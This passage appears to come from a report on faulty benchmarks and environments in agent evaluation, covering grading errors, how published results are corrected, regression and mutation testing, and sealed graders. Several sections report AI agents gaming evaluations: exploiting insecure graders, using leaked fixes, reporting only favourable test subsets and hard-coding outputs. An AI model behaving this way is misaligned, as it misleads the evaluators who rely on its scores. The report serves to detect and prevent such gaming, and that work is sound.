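Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and some of its tasks take place on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. They report that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points, which is the most an agent could lose with 28% of those tasks broken.

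SWE-bench Verified also has faults that lower scores. Brand and Denain inspected 40 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid, mostly because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. From this they estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is invalid. The leading agent's score of 62.2% under stronger tests may therefore be somewhat too low, since those tests can only turn passes into failures.

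False fails lower the scores of strong agents the most, since they have more successes to lose. The largest corrections for false fails come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six benchmarks to find out whether the models, the graders or the questions were at fault. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer of √6P/18. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the reviewers blamed the model for only 4 of 152 supposed errors. The table shows the average accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol before and after the corrections.

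| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of these gains are hard to interpret because, on the first four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, then removed the flawed ones. They could not have found answers that the grader had wrongly accepted, so their review was unlikely to lower the score. On HLE-Physics, the smaller question set could account for the whole rise. If the model had scored zero on the 86 missing questions, its original successes would give it a score of 82% on the remaining 116.

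On PRISM-Physics, by contrast, the same calculation raises the score only from 13% to 18%, so most of the gain must come from better grading. CMT-Benchmark provides the cleanest comparison because the physicists dropped only one question, repaired 29 and kept the same grader. The score rose by 26 points. Ansari and colleagues write that the repairs did not make the physics easier, but adding a missing assumption necessarily gives the model more information.

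Experts can also leave gaps in their own questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. The questions required numerical answers so the grader would not have to recognise equivalent formulas. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

After the final runs, the team discovered that two problems had not fully specified their conventions, and it allowed for the agents' different choices. Each problem is worth two points, so a grader that accepted only one convention for each could have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by up to four points, twice as many as it lost from its one failure.

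It is sensible to check the answer key whenever a strong model disagrees with it. *PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark of theoretical physics, requires this check before counting an answer as a model's error, and applies the resulting decision to all models. Reviewing only disagreements will still miss wrong answers that match a wrong key. This risk is small when the answer is a long number that nobody could guess, and larger when an AI judge compares explanations or formulas.

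### From exploitable to exploited

The main objection to audits is that a grader can be exploitable without any model having exploited it. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack's exploit passed nearly every task, but in CAISI's log review, models almost never passed without a real fix. Discounting those models' scores because the benchmark was insecure would have been a mistake.

The objection is strong against the BenchJack results, which show how high a determined attacker could push the false-pass rate *a* in the earlier formula, because a published score depends on the rate for the agent that earned it. The objection does not apply to the SWE-bench studies, because real agents produced the wrong patches, which had already counted towards their scores. It partly applies to the null-agent results, since a real agent may have passed those τ-bench tasks legitimately, but its developer can't show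 this from the score alone.

The objection also weakens over time, because a low rate of exploitation describes only the models in the study. Newer models have sometimes used leaked fixes far more often than older ones. If developers train agents in an exploitable environment, the training will reward any exploit an agent happens to find. An audit is most useful before agents exploit a fault, when fixing it doesn't require correcting any scores.

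An audit can also help evaluators find actual exploitation. Log reviewers often miss unfamiliar exploits, but once an auditor has described a flaw, reviewers can search old transcripts for signs of it. If the evaluator kept the agents' submissions, it can regrade them with the repaired grader, as Yu and colleagues did. Regrading gives the most direct measure of false passes, but it works only when the fault lies in the final grading and the saved work is complete. If the flaw affected what the agent did during the task, the evaluator has to rerun the same agent on the repaired benchmark.

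The evidence for one flaw in CVE-Bench is nearly complete. The developers saw an agent use a shortcut, identified the grader fault that allowed it, fixed the fault and found that success rates fell. For most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack reported, the only evidence is that they could be exploited.

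## How often published results are corrected

An auditor who finds a faulty grader can repair it, but the papers that reported inflated scores may never change. Let *m* be the share of published results that contain a material bug, *d* the share of those bugs that someone discovers, and *c* the share of discovered bugs that lead to a visible correction. The share of all results that receive a correction is then:

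correction rate = *m* × *d* × *c*

The number of errata depends on how many papers contain a material bug, how often people find it, and how often the authors then correct it, so counting errata doesn't measure any of these rates separately. Two corrections per 1,000 papers could mean that 0.4% of papers contain a material bug, people find all of them, and authors correct half. It could also mean that 20% of papers contain one, people find a tenth of them, and authors correct a tenth of those.

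A bug is material here if fixing it would change a paper's ranking of methods or move a score by more than its stated margin of error. One bug in a shared simulator can distort many papers and leaderboard entries, so the number of affected results can be much larger than the number of bugs.

Nobody appears to have published this rate, or measured any of its three parts, for reinforcement learning or language-model agents. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) say in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence on critiques of published papers is scarce.

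### The nearest counts

The closest figure for *m* comes from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that might change a result or mislead a typical reader, in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

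Human reviewers confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes of all kinds that they checked from those the GPT-5 checker had flagged. GPT-5 had rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and the reviewers agreed on 62. In a separate test, the checker caught only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. It also read only the papers and not their code, so it could miss a simulator bug, such as a hole in a maze wall, that leaves a paper's text, formulas and tables consistent with one another.

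Reproduction studies do run code, and their success rates vary a good deal:

- *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) covers 255 papers that its author tried to reimplement between 2012 and 2017 without first looking at the original code. The attempt succeeded for 162 of them (63.5%).
- *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports full or partial success for 11 of 22 studies. With both code and data available the figure was 6 of 7, and with data alone it was 5 of 15.
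- *CORE-Bench* (2024) reviews the entries to a 2022 reproducibility challenge. Of 28 attempts on papers with public code and data, 10 reproduced the paper only partly.

The number of failed attempts in these studies doesn't measure how common bugs are. An attempt to reproduce a result may fail because the paper left out a setting, and it may succeed even though the original result was wrong. If a simulated maze has a hole in its wall, anyone who reruns the original code will get the original score, and so may someone who rewrites the agent but keeps the simulator.

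A much larger effort took place around ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 accepted papers in 19 days. An automatic judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. 266 papers, or 12%, counted as fully reproduced.

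The 23% is hard to interpret. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so some of the contested claims may reflect errors in the rerun rather than in the paper. Participants also chose their own papers. Hugging Face, the company that ran the event, told them to browse for interesting ones and offered prizes for the best reproductions, so the papers may not represent the conference. They also cover all of machine learning, not just agents. Still, a random sample of agent papers, examined in the same way and then checked by people, would come close to measuring *m*. If the true rate were 5%, about 200 papers would be enough to estimate it to within three percentage points.

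Two surveys cover related problems. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reviews that had found data leakage in 17 scientific fields. Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training. The reviews named 294 affected papers, but each review had picked its own papers, so the total cannot be converted into an overall rate. The agent-benchmark checklist of 2025 does allow a rate to be calculated, because its developers assessed a set of ten benchmarks. But a faulty benchmark can still give a roughly correct score to an agent that never triggers the fault.

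### Implementations that should agree

Another way to look for errors is to compare programs meant to implement the same algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO, a standard training algorithm, on HalfCheetah. With the same network and settings, the average returns over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher could have beaten TRPO much more easily by choosing the weakest implementation.

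In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 56 Atari games with five implementations of PPO, using the same settings throughout and five runs per game. Half of the runs with three of the implementations beat a professional human tester's score, compared with fewer than 15% with the other two, from RLlib and Tianshou. They suspect critical bugs in those two but did not track them down.

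They did trace one difference among the three stronger libraries. OpenAI's original PPO code let an Atari game run past the usual limit of 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. On Atlantis, it averaged 2,088,141 points without that limit and 848,218 with it, and the lower score was close to those of the other two libraries. This supports Toromanoff and colleagues' suspicion about the published PPO score on this game.

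Hundal and colleagues used a different implementation to repeat three experiments from a 2017 study that recommended settings for an algorithm called DDPG and has more than 300 citations. Two of the three findings changed. A network size and a reward scale that had each appeared to be the best were no better than at least one alternative. This can happen without a bug in either implementation, so the result mostly shows how fragile the recommendations were.

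Hundal and colleagues also found 23 papers that treated implementations as interchangeable, 16 of them from NeurIPS and ICML in 2023. They searched for papers with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title that mentioned at least two popular libraries. A rate can't be calculated without knowing how many papers compared algorithms in this way, and nobody has rerun all 23 to see which conclusions hold.

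### How a correction reaches readers

Authors can correct a preprint by posting a new version. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) explains that the preprint server arXiv keeps every earlier version with its date, so readers can compare them. But copies elsewhere may not be updated. The CUDA-L1 page, for example, still shows the old average. Authors can also withdraw a preprint, often with little explanation. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) draws on 6,018 papers from all fields that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. A language model judged that only 2,190 of the withdrawal notices, or 36%, clearly specified the error.

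When the fault is in a benchmark, its developers usually release a new version. This protects later results but doesn't correct old scores, and readers may compare scores from different versions, as happened with Meta-World. Rescoring a leaderboard avoids this problem if someone kept the submissions. CAISI recommends that evaluators publish their transcripts, and suggests that those who want to keep part of a test secret could release a representative subset.

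Other researchers sometimes rerun published work and publish the results. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, the developers of the Atari agent SimPLe claimed it beat the established agent Rainbow when both had little training data. A different team then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a broader case from 2021. Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their developers had claimed. These were weaknesses in tuning and statistics, which are easier to find from published scores than a bug in the code.

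A formal erratum is the clearest way to correct a published result, and the developers of the Atari agent C51 published one for their time-limit mistake. But most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that the largest ones have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, no mechanism for attaching an erratum, and no power to compel anyone to withdraw an accepted paper. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) lets authors make minor changes for a short period after the conference. A separate policy, *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (NeurIPS, 2024), covers falsification, collusion and other misconduct. Its sanctions mostly penalize the people involved, so they don't help an honest author correct a bug discovered two years later.

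Journals have better procedures for correcting articles, but they do not always use them. *Academ-AI* (2024) tracks journal and conference articles that appear to contain undisclosed AI-written text. Only 15 articles, 3.0% of the collection, had been corrected, five of them without a formal notice. This rate is a poor guide to how editors would handle a simulator bug. Readers cannot spot a bug just by reading the article, as they can a stray chatbot phrase, but editors may consider a wrong result more urgent to correct.

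Researchers now have more places to publish a failed reproduction. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, would become an official track of the 2026 conference and would welcome careful negative results as much as confirmations. NeurIPS accepted 16 papers for the track. The conference received more than 27,000 ordinary submissions in 2025.

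### Known corrections

Six cases from games, robotics and language-model agents give an idea of the delays and the amounts involved:

| Result | Claimed | Corrected | Who found the error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on Atlantis | 2017 | 2019, by others | Researchers rerunning Atari games | 2.31 million points, against 0.85 million in a 2025 rerun with the time limit |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 on SWE-bench | 2024 | 2024, by others | Researchers reading its patches | 12.47% to between 3.97% and 5.49% |
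| MOORE against Soft Modularization on Meta-World | 2024 | 2025, by others | Researchers rerunning both methods | 16.9 points ahead to 1.7 behind |
| AI CUDA Engineer | February 2025 | Four days later, with a new paper in September | A Twitter user | Headline of 10–100x to a preliminary 1.1–2x |
| CUDA-L1 | July 2025 | 2025, in a later version | An outside tester, perhaps also the team | Mean speed-up of 17.7x to 3.12x |
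| IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench Verified | Early 2026 | 2026 | Outsiders reading its transcripts | 81.4% to 76.2% |

Outsiders were involved in every case. The three teams that corrected their own claims had all released material that others could inspect, such as kernels or transcripts. For PPO, SWE-agent and MOORE, the correction came in another team's paper, so someone who reads only the original paper can easily miss it.

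The table can't show the typical delay or size of corrections. It includes only bugs that somebody has found, so errors that have gone unnoticed for ten years are missing. A fall from 17.7x to 3.12x also attracts more attention than a fall from 1.5x to 1.4x.

### Why known corrections undercount

Researchers look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. Suppose a field's new methods start with 100 bugs that raise their scores and 100 that lower them. If developers remove 90 of the bugs that lower scores but only 10 of the bugs that raise them, 90 of the 100 remaining bugs favour the new methods.

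Those percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But individual cases fit the pattern. The repairs to CORE-Bench followed a low score for Opus 4.5, and the physicists who corrected benchmark questions mostly started with questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong.

Very high scores also raise suspicion. The CVE-Bench team investigated because GPT-4o did too well on a hard task, and a score of almost a million points on Q\*bert is hard to overlook. Bugs that inflate scores are therefore most likely to go unnoticed when the improvement is plausible, like the nine-point gain that Marius Buleandra almost reported.

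A team proposing a rival method has little reason to look for bugs that lower the baseline, because they make its own method look better. A team that compared its algorithm with PPO as implemented in RLlib or Tianshou could have published a large but entirely spurious gain even if its own code had no bugs. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an optimiser (a program that adjusts a network's weights during training) seemed to beat a standard one because its developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who discovered this reported it only on Twitter, explaining that the research community would not value a publication about it, so a count of errata or papers would not include the correction.

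Finding a bug also requires access to the code, and often to the logs. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) points out that released code can contain methodological mistakes that invalidate an experiment but can't be seen in the paper. Even when code is available, *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) notes that developers of reinforcement-learning software often stop maintaining it after publication, leaving later users with outdated dependencies and unsolved problems.

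Automatic comparisons of papers with their code may help, but so far they mostly look for mismatches between the two rather than bugs. *ReproBridge* (2026) records 238 contradictions, such as a learning rate of 0.0001 in a paper and 0.001 in its code. Its developers have not had people validate these findings, and they caution that only controlled experiments could show the effect on performance. *SciCoQA* (2026), a dataset for testing whether language models can find such mismatches, deliberately excludes bugs because a bug does not depend on how the paper describes the method. A comparison can therefore miss a grader that matches its description in the paper but passes an agent that crashed.

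A correction also does little good if people keep using the old number. Researchers often copy a competing method's score from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method. Even formally retracted papers often continue to be cited. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 397 retracted scientific papers and found that 212 (53%) were still being cited a year or more later. Some of those citations may have mentioned the retraction, but a bug report on a code-hosting site is much easier to miss than a retraction notice.

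### Whether popular benchmarks correct themselves

A more optimistic view is that important errors get fixed quickly, because a popular benchmark has thousands of users and many of them would like to prove a rival wrong. Outsiders quickly found the errors in the Sakana AI and IQuest-Coder-V1 cases, which supports this view. A similar bug in an obscure benchmark might never be noticed, but few people would rely on its scores.

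A benchmark's popularity seems to help most in correcting claims that look too good to be true and come with public evidence. It has helped less with less obvious faults. SWE-bench was among the most closely watched agent benchmarks, but its tests still accepted wrong patches at the end of 2025, although Aleithan and colleagues had reported the problem in 2024. Atari games were the standard test for reinforcement learning for years, yet Hundal and colleagues did not find the missing time limit in OpenAI's PPO code until six years after Toromanoff and colleagues had questioned the Atlantis score.

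Repairing a benchmark does not automatically correct the results obtained with it. The SWE-bench team replaced its leaky containers, but IQuest-Coder-V1's developers were still using old copies months later. After the repairs to KernelBench, each team that had published speed-ups had to decide for itself whether to recalculate them.

Coding agents could make bugs much easier to find. Volunteers using them went through more than 2,000 ICML papers in less than three weeks. Easier discovery would raise *d*, the share of bugs that someone finds, but would not by itself raise *c*, because a conference without an erratum process has nowhere to record the findings.

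## Regression tests for environments and what they catch

A *regression test* is a check that developers rerun after every change to a program to confirm that its behaviour has not changed by accident. These tests can find some bugs before anyone trains an agent or publishes a score. For an environment, they range from simple checks of the interface to a full recalculation of the score.

### Interface, reset and seeding checks

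The easiest tests confirm that an environment follows the rules of its library. Gymnasium provides the function check_env for this purpose, and recommends running it on every new environment and as part of a project's automatic tests. It checks that the environment declares which actions it accepts and which observations it can return, that its output matches those declarations, and that each step returns new data. If an environment keeps overwriting one array, an agent that saves its past observations ends up with many copies of the latest one.

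A value can fit the declaration and still be wrong. Another checker, in Stable Baselines3 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker*), takes ten random steps and looks for infinite or undefined numbers. Gou and Lu point out that checks of this kind would accept a value left over from the previous step. Such checks would also have accepted the 84 contact forces that were zero in Ant, because zero is a valid force.

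To test seeding, check_env resets the environment twice with the same seed and compares the first observations. It then resets twice more, takes one step with the same action each time, and compares the observation, the reward and whether the episode ended. A mismatch usually means that some state carried over through the reset, or that the environment draws random numbers from a source the seed does not control.

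The function tests only one step. According to a comment in the code, this should be enough for most environments, but the test will miss a leftover value that affects the score only at step 50. The function also confirms that different seeds put the random-number generator in different states, but it does not compare the resulting levels, so a maze program that builds the same maze for every seed would pass. Developers can catch both kinds of bug by replaying whole episodes and counting distinct levels.

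### Stored trajectories

A reference trajectory is a recording of one or more episodes, with the seed, the actions and everything the environment returned. After each change, the test replays the actions and compares the new output with the recording. It catches unintended changes in behaviour even when they come from software the environment depends on. A recording of Ant made before MuJoCo 2.0 would have exposed the missing contact forces the first time someone replayed it on the new version.

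A regression test that compares a simulator's behaviour with a recording can't find a bug that predates the recording. The test also fails when a developer fixes such a bug, and someone then has to decide which behaviour is right. It checks only the situations in the recording. A legged robot that moves at random soon falls over, so recordings of random actions barely test how the simulator handles running.

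### Comparison with a second implementation

Comparing two implementations of an environment can reveal bugs present from the start, unless both contain the same mistake. Developers usually make this comparison when they rewrite a slow environment to run faster. Gou and Lu report that EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel, has tests that compare its environments with a reference. *JaxMARL* (2023) describes checking a fast version of the card game Hanabi against 10,000 action sequences from the original program. Trained models chose the actions, so the games were probably closer to a capable agent's play than random games would have been.

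BuGhanem, Capuano and colleagues (2026) report a similar test in *stable-envs-v1* for four of the 80 environments in their library. They started the old and new versions of each from the same state and gave both the same 20 actions. The largest difference was 4 × 10⁻¹³ in one environment and exactly zero in the other three. Twenty steps are too few to reveal a fault that appears only late in an episode, such as a mishandled time limit.

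In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a language model produce fast versions of five environments and tested them at four levels. At the first level they tested single components, and at the second, how the components work together. At the third they compared whole episodes under the same seeds and actions. At the fourth they trained agents in one version and ran them in the other.

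In the largest project, a simulator of Pokémon battles, component tests caught 68% of the bugs, interaction tests 24% and whole-episode tests 8%. These shares partly reflect the order of the tests, since a bug caught at the first level never reaches the third. An experiment on HalfCheetah gives better evidence that the component and interaction tests matter. The language model produced a correct simulator after five rounds of changes when it had all three kinds of test, but had not produced one after 42 rounds with whole-episode tests alone. One bug was a wrong sign in the formula for a force that arises when the robot's parts rotate. A whole-episode test showed that the two robots moved differently, but not why. The paper reports only one run with each set of tests, so the exact numbers of rounds mean little.

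The fourth level can be hard to interpret. Agents trained in the new HalfCheetah averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the reference version. This 107-point gap exceeds the paper's 100-point margin for calling two versions equivalent, yet the table marks the pair as equivalent. Karten and colleagues also warn that a stronger agent may reach situations that weaker ones never visit, so they recommend repeating the test as agents improve.

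If the original environment has a hole in its maze wall, a faithful copy will have the same hole, and every test that compares the two will pass. Finding such a bug requires a test that does not use another program as its reference.

### Invariants and scripted policies

An *invariant* is a statement that must be true at every step, whatever the agent does. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives examples for a simulated network served by drones. Battery charge and packet loss must stay between 0% and 100%, the number of users served can't exceed the number of users, and the allocated bandwidth must equal the total available. For Ant, a test could check that the contact forces on a robot standing still support its weight. The test would fail if all 84 contact force values were zero.

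A limit on the score is also an invariant. If the shortest legal route through the maze takes 15 steps, no return can exceed 0.86, so a return of 0.94 proves that something is wrong. The test catches the error only if some agent walks through the faulty cell. In a small maze, a program can try every move from every cell, which takes only 1,600 attempts on a 20 × 20 grid. A physics simulator has too many states for this. Invariants also miss errors that stay within the limits, such as the unequal friction of Walker2d's feet.

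Bista recommends running simple scripted policies before training anything. If one of them gets an impossible result, the environment is wrong. Each policy is good at finding different faults:

- A do-nothing policy reveals points that the grader awards for no work, as null agents did in τ-bench.
- A random policy reveals crashes and rewards that an agent can easily hit by accident.
- A greedy policy, which always takes the largest immediate reward, can reveal a reward that the agent can collect again and again.
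- A known-good policy reveals impossible tasks and graders that reject correct work, which the other three can't do.

None of them will find an exploit that takes a long search, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek.

Developers can also use a very simple environment to test the training program. *PufferLib* (2024) includes a set of tiny tasks that are trivial for a correct program and impossible for one with certain common bugs. Each takes less than a minute on one processor core. In *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019), a similar set exposed a broken component in one library's version of the Rainbow algorithm, which did badly where the simpler DQN did well. If an agent solves such tasks but fails in a new environment, the problem is more likely to be in the environment than in the training program.

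### Recalculating the score

The last test uses a separate program, running where the agent can't change anything, to recalculate the score from a raw record of events. It catches tampering and errors in running totals, such as when Gymnasium's log dropped the first rewards. Like the step ledger, it can't detect an error inside the simulator, such as a hole in the maze wall.

### A packet counter that never resets

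Bista lists packet counters that accumulate across episodes as a common bug in network simulators. In the example below, an agent chooses routes for data packets, and its score is throughput, the average number of packets delivered per step.

```
create():
    delivered = 0

reset(seed):
    random = new_generator(seed)
    t = 0
    in_transit = []
    # missing line: delivered = 0

step(action):
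    t = t + 1
    send_packets(action, random)     # each packet needs five steps to arrive
    delivered = delivered + count_arrivals()
    if t == 100:
        reward = delivered / 100     # throughput; the episode ends
    else:
        reward = 0
```

Suppose a fixed routing rule sends 800 packets in each episode and 600 arrive. Its true throughput is always 6. The simulator reports 6 for the first episode, 12 for the second, 18 for the third and 300 for the fiftieth. On a graph this looks like steady learning, although the rule never changes. An agent trained for twice as many episodes would also look about twice as good.

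The table shows how the tests would do if the network can carry at most 10 packets per step:

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| check_env | Pass | It takes too few steps for any packet to arrive |
| Same seed and actions for two whole episodes | Fail | Throughput is 6, then 12 |
| One stored episode, replayed in a new simulator | Pass | The counter starts at zero |
| Two stored episodes in a row, from a correct version | Fail | The second should give 6 but gives 12 |
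| Second implementation, two episodes | Fail | One program reports 6 and the other 12 |
| Throughput of at most 10 | Fail | The second episode gives 12 |
| Packet loss between 0% and 100% | Fail | 1 − 1,200/800 is −50% |
| Do-nothing policy in a new simulator | Pass | Nothing arrives, so the score is 0 |
| Do-nothing policy after the fixed rule | Fail | It scores 6 without sending a packet |
| Recount from the packet log | Fail | The log shows 600 arrivals, the counter 1,200 |

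All three tests that pass use a new simulator or very short episodes. Programmers often start each test with a fresh copy of the program so that one test can't affect another, but this hides the bug. The two range checks can also miss the bug. If the network could carry 100 packets per step, the throughput check would not fail until the seventeenth episode. If the counter of sent packets also never reset, the calculated loss would stay at a believable 25%.

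### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, the method behind Gou and Lu's planted faults, developers can measure a set of tests by counting how many planted bugs it finds. A program makes many copies of the code with one small change in each, such as a deleted line or a reversed sign. Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and the tests *kill* it if at least one of them fails. Some changes have no effect on behaviour, so no test could detect them, and these mutants don't count:

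mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − mutants that behave like the original)

Suppose a tool makes 20 mutants. Two behave like the original, so they are excluded, and the tests kill 15 of the other 18. The score is 15/18, or 83%. The developers can then add tests to catch the three that survived.

One mutant of the correct packet simulator might lack the line that empties the list of packets in transit. About 30 packets from the end of one episode would then arrive at the start of the next, raising throughput from 6.0 to 6.3. A 5% gain like this is more dangerous than a fifty-fold one because people will believe it. Both range checks would pass, since 6.3 is below 10 and the loss is 21%, but replaying two whole episodes with the same seed would kill the mutant.

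In reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly planted bugs in the training process. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected real faults from programmers' questions and code repositories and turned them into 15 kinds of mutation. Their tool implements eight, including shortening training and changing how much the agent values future rewards. Each test is a starting position for a trained agent. Because chance affects training, they trained ten normal and ten mutated agents on matching seeds and compared each pair's successes statistically.

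They tried this with two sets of starting positions. The weak set contained the 50 that the normal agent handled most comfortably out of 200 random ones. For the strong set, a neural network picked 100 on which it expected the mutated agent to fail. The table gives the average share of agent pairs in which the tests detected the mutation:

| Task and training algorithm | Weak set | Strong set |
|---|---|---|
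| CartPole (balancing a pole), DQN | 66% | 71% |
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% |

Easy starting positions were almost useless on several of the harder tasks, and on Humanoid even the strong set missed most mutations. The choice of mutants matters too. An earlier tool, RLMutation, produced mutants for CartPole and LunarLander that both sets killed at least 82% of the time, so its scores barely differed between a good set and a bad one.

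Thomas and colleagues changed training settings and left the simulator's code alone, so their figures don't measure how many simulator bugs a test suite would find. Measuring that should take less compute, because replays and scripted policies need no training, whereas they had to train ten agents for each version of each mutation.

### Version numbers

When a test shows that an environment's behaviour has changed, users need to know. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) promised to raise an environment's version number with every change, for example from CartPole-v0 to CartPole-v1, because results from before and after would not be comparable. *Gymnasium* (2024) keeps this convention for any change in behaviour, including bug fixes. A bug fix in ordinary software usually changes only the last part of the version number, and users expect to install it without trouble, but a bug fix in a benchmark can make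 every earlier score obsolete.

The contact forces in Ant disappeared without a change to Ant's version number because the change was in MuJoCo. To prevent this, developers also have to *pin*, or fix, the exact version of all the software the environment uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends packaging the whole environment as a container image identified by a hash, and showing the environment version next to each score on leaderboards.

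Some environments can't be pinned because they include live websites. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes software that saves the benchmark version, package version, exact state of the code, operating system and time with each result, so users can see what differed between two runs. This helps explain a changed score, although nobody can restore the old website.

When developers deliberately change an environment's behaviour, they should raise the version number, record new reference trajectories and rerun the standard baselines. The baselines matter because a change can affect methods unequally, as when Meta-World's new rewards raised some methods' scores far more than others'. Developers should also keep the old version available and runnable, unlike the early Meta-World version that probably produced PCGrad's published score. These steps take computing time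 and maintenance.

### Rounding errors and false alarms

Exact replay often fails when the test moves to another machine. Two builds of a simulator may do the same arithmetic in a different order, so rounding can give them slightly different results. If a difference of 10⁻¹⁵, like the one between Gou and Lu's two MuJoCo builds, doubles every ten steps, it reaches 0.001 after about 400 steps and 1 after about 500. By then the two robots may be doing entirely different things, even though neither build has a bug.

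One solution is to require exact matches only on a fixed machine with fixed software and allow a small tolerance elsewhere. Another is to restore the recorded state before every step so that rounding errors can't build up. This requires a simulator that can save its complete state, as BuGhanem and colleagues' library can. Karten and colleagues allowed differences of up to 0.001 per step on HalfCheetah. Over 1,000 steps, reward errors of that size add up to at most one point, which hardly matters when agents score around 1,000.

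A tolerance that is too tight produces false alarms. Four of the 140 tests for the new HalfCheetah failed because it stored numbers with less precision than the tests assumed, and one of the six tests for a Pong simulator failed because of the test's sample size. False alarms become more likely as a suite grows. If ten independent statistical tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a correct program will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time. If these tests run after every change, developers will start to ignore failures, including real ones. It is better to run fast, exact tests after each change and save the statistical tests, with more samples, for new releases.

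### Separate graders and sealed test data

None of these tests protects a score if the agent can alter the environment or the grader, as BenchJack's exploits often did. Some evaluators in 2026 therefore put the grader out of the agent's reach. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a language model repairs a faulty game-playing or control agent. The language model works in one container, with the source code and the faulty agent. A second container holds an untouched copy of the environment, runs the repaired agent and calculates the score. Neither container has internet access.

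The language model can edit its own copy of the environment without affecting the score, because a second container scores the agent on an untouched copy. The design is still a plan, and it would not protect against bugs in the untouched copy. If the language model found a bug in the source code that left a hole in a maze wall, it could train the agent to walk through the hole, and the second container would award the points.

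In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement, asking coding agents to improve published machine-learning models in fields such as chemistry and astronomy. In a pilot study, agents with the original code and all the data gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. For example, some reported results for only a favourable part of the test set, and some hard-coded the final outputs.

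For the main study, the team removed the test data from the agents' containers. Each agent submitted its code and trained model, a second agent ran them on the hidden test data, and a third audited the logs for signs of cheating. The auditors flagged none of the runs on the 25 tasks. Three other agents rechecked half the runs and agreed, and auditors from all three model families recognised every known case of cheating from the pilot. The team had also repaired the data splits and standardised the evaluation scripts, so hiding the test data may not account for the whole improvement.

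Even with the data hidden, at least one of the four agents beat the best published result on each of the 20 benchmarks, by between 1.1% and 64.4%. These margins come from the best of four attempts on the test data, so they are somewhat inflated, as the best of several seeds would be. Reveron-Fonseca's sealed maps limited this kind of selection.

Before accepting a task, Zhong and colleagues also reran the published model and required its score to match the paper's. Three benchmarks needed training code that the original release did not include. This check can expose a faulty set-up or a missing step before any agent starts work, but it cannot expose a bug in the original grader.
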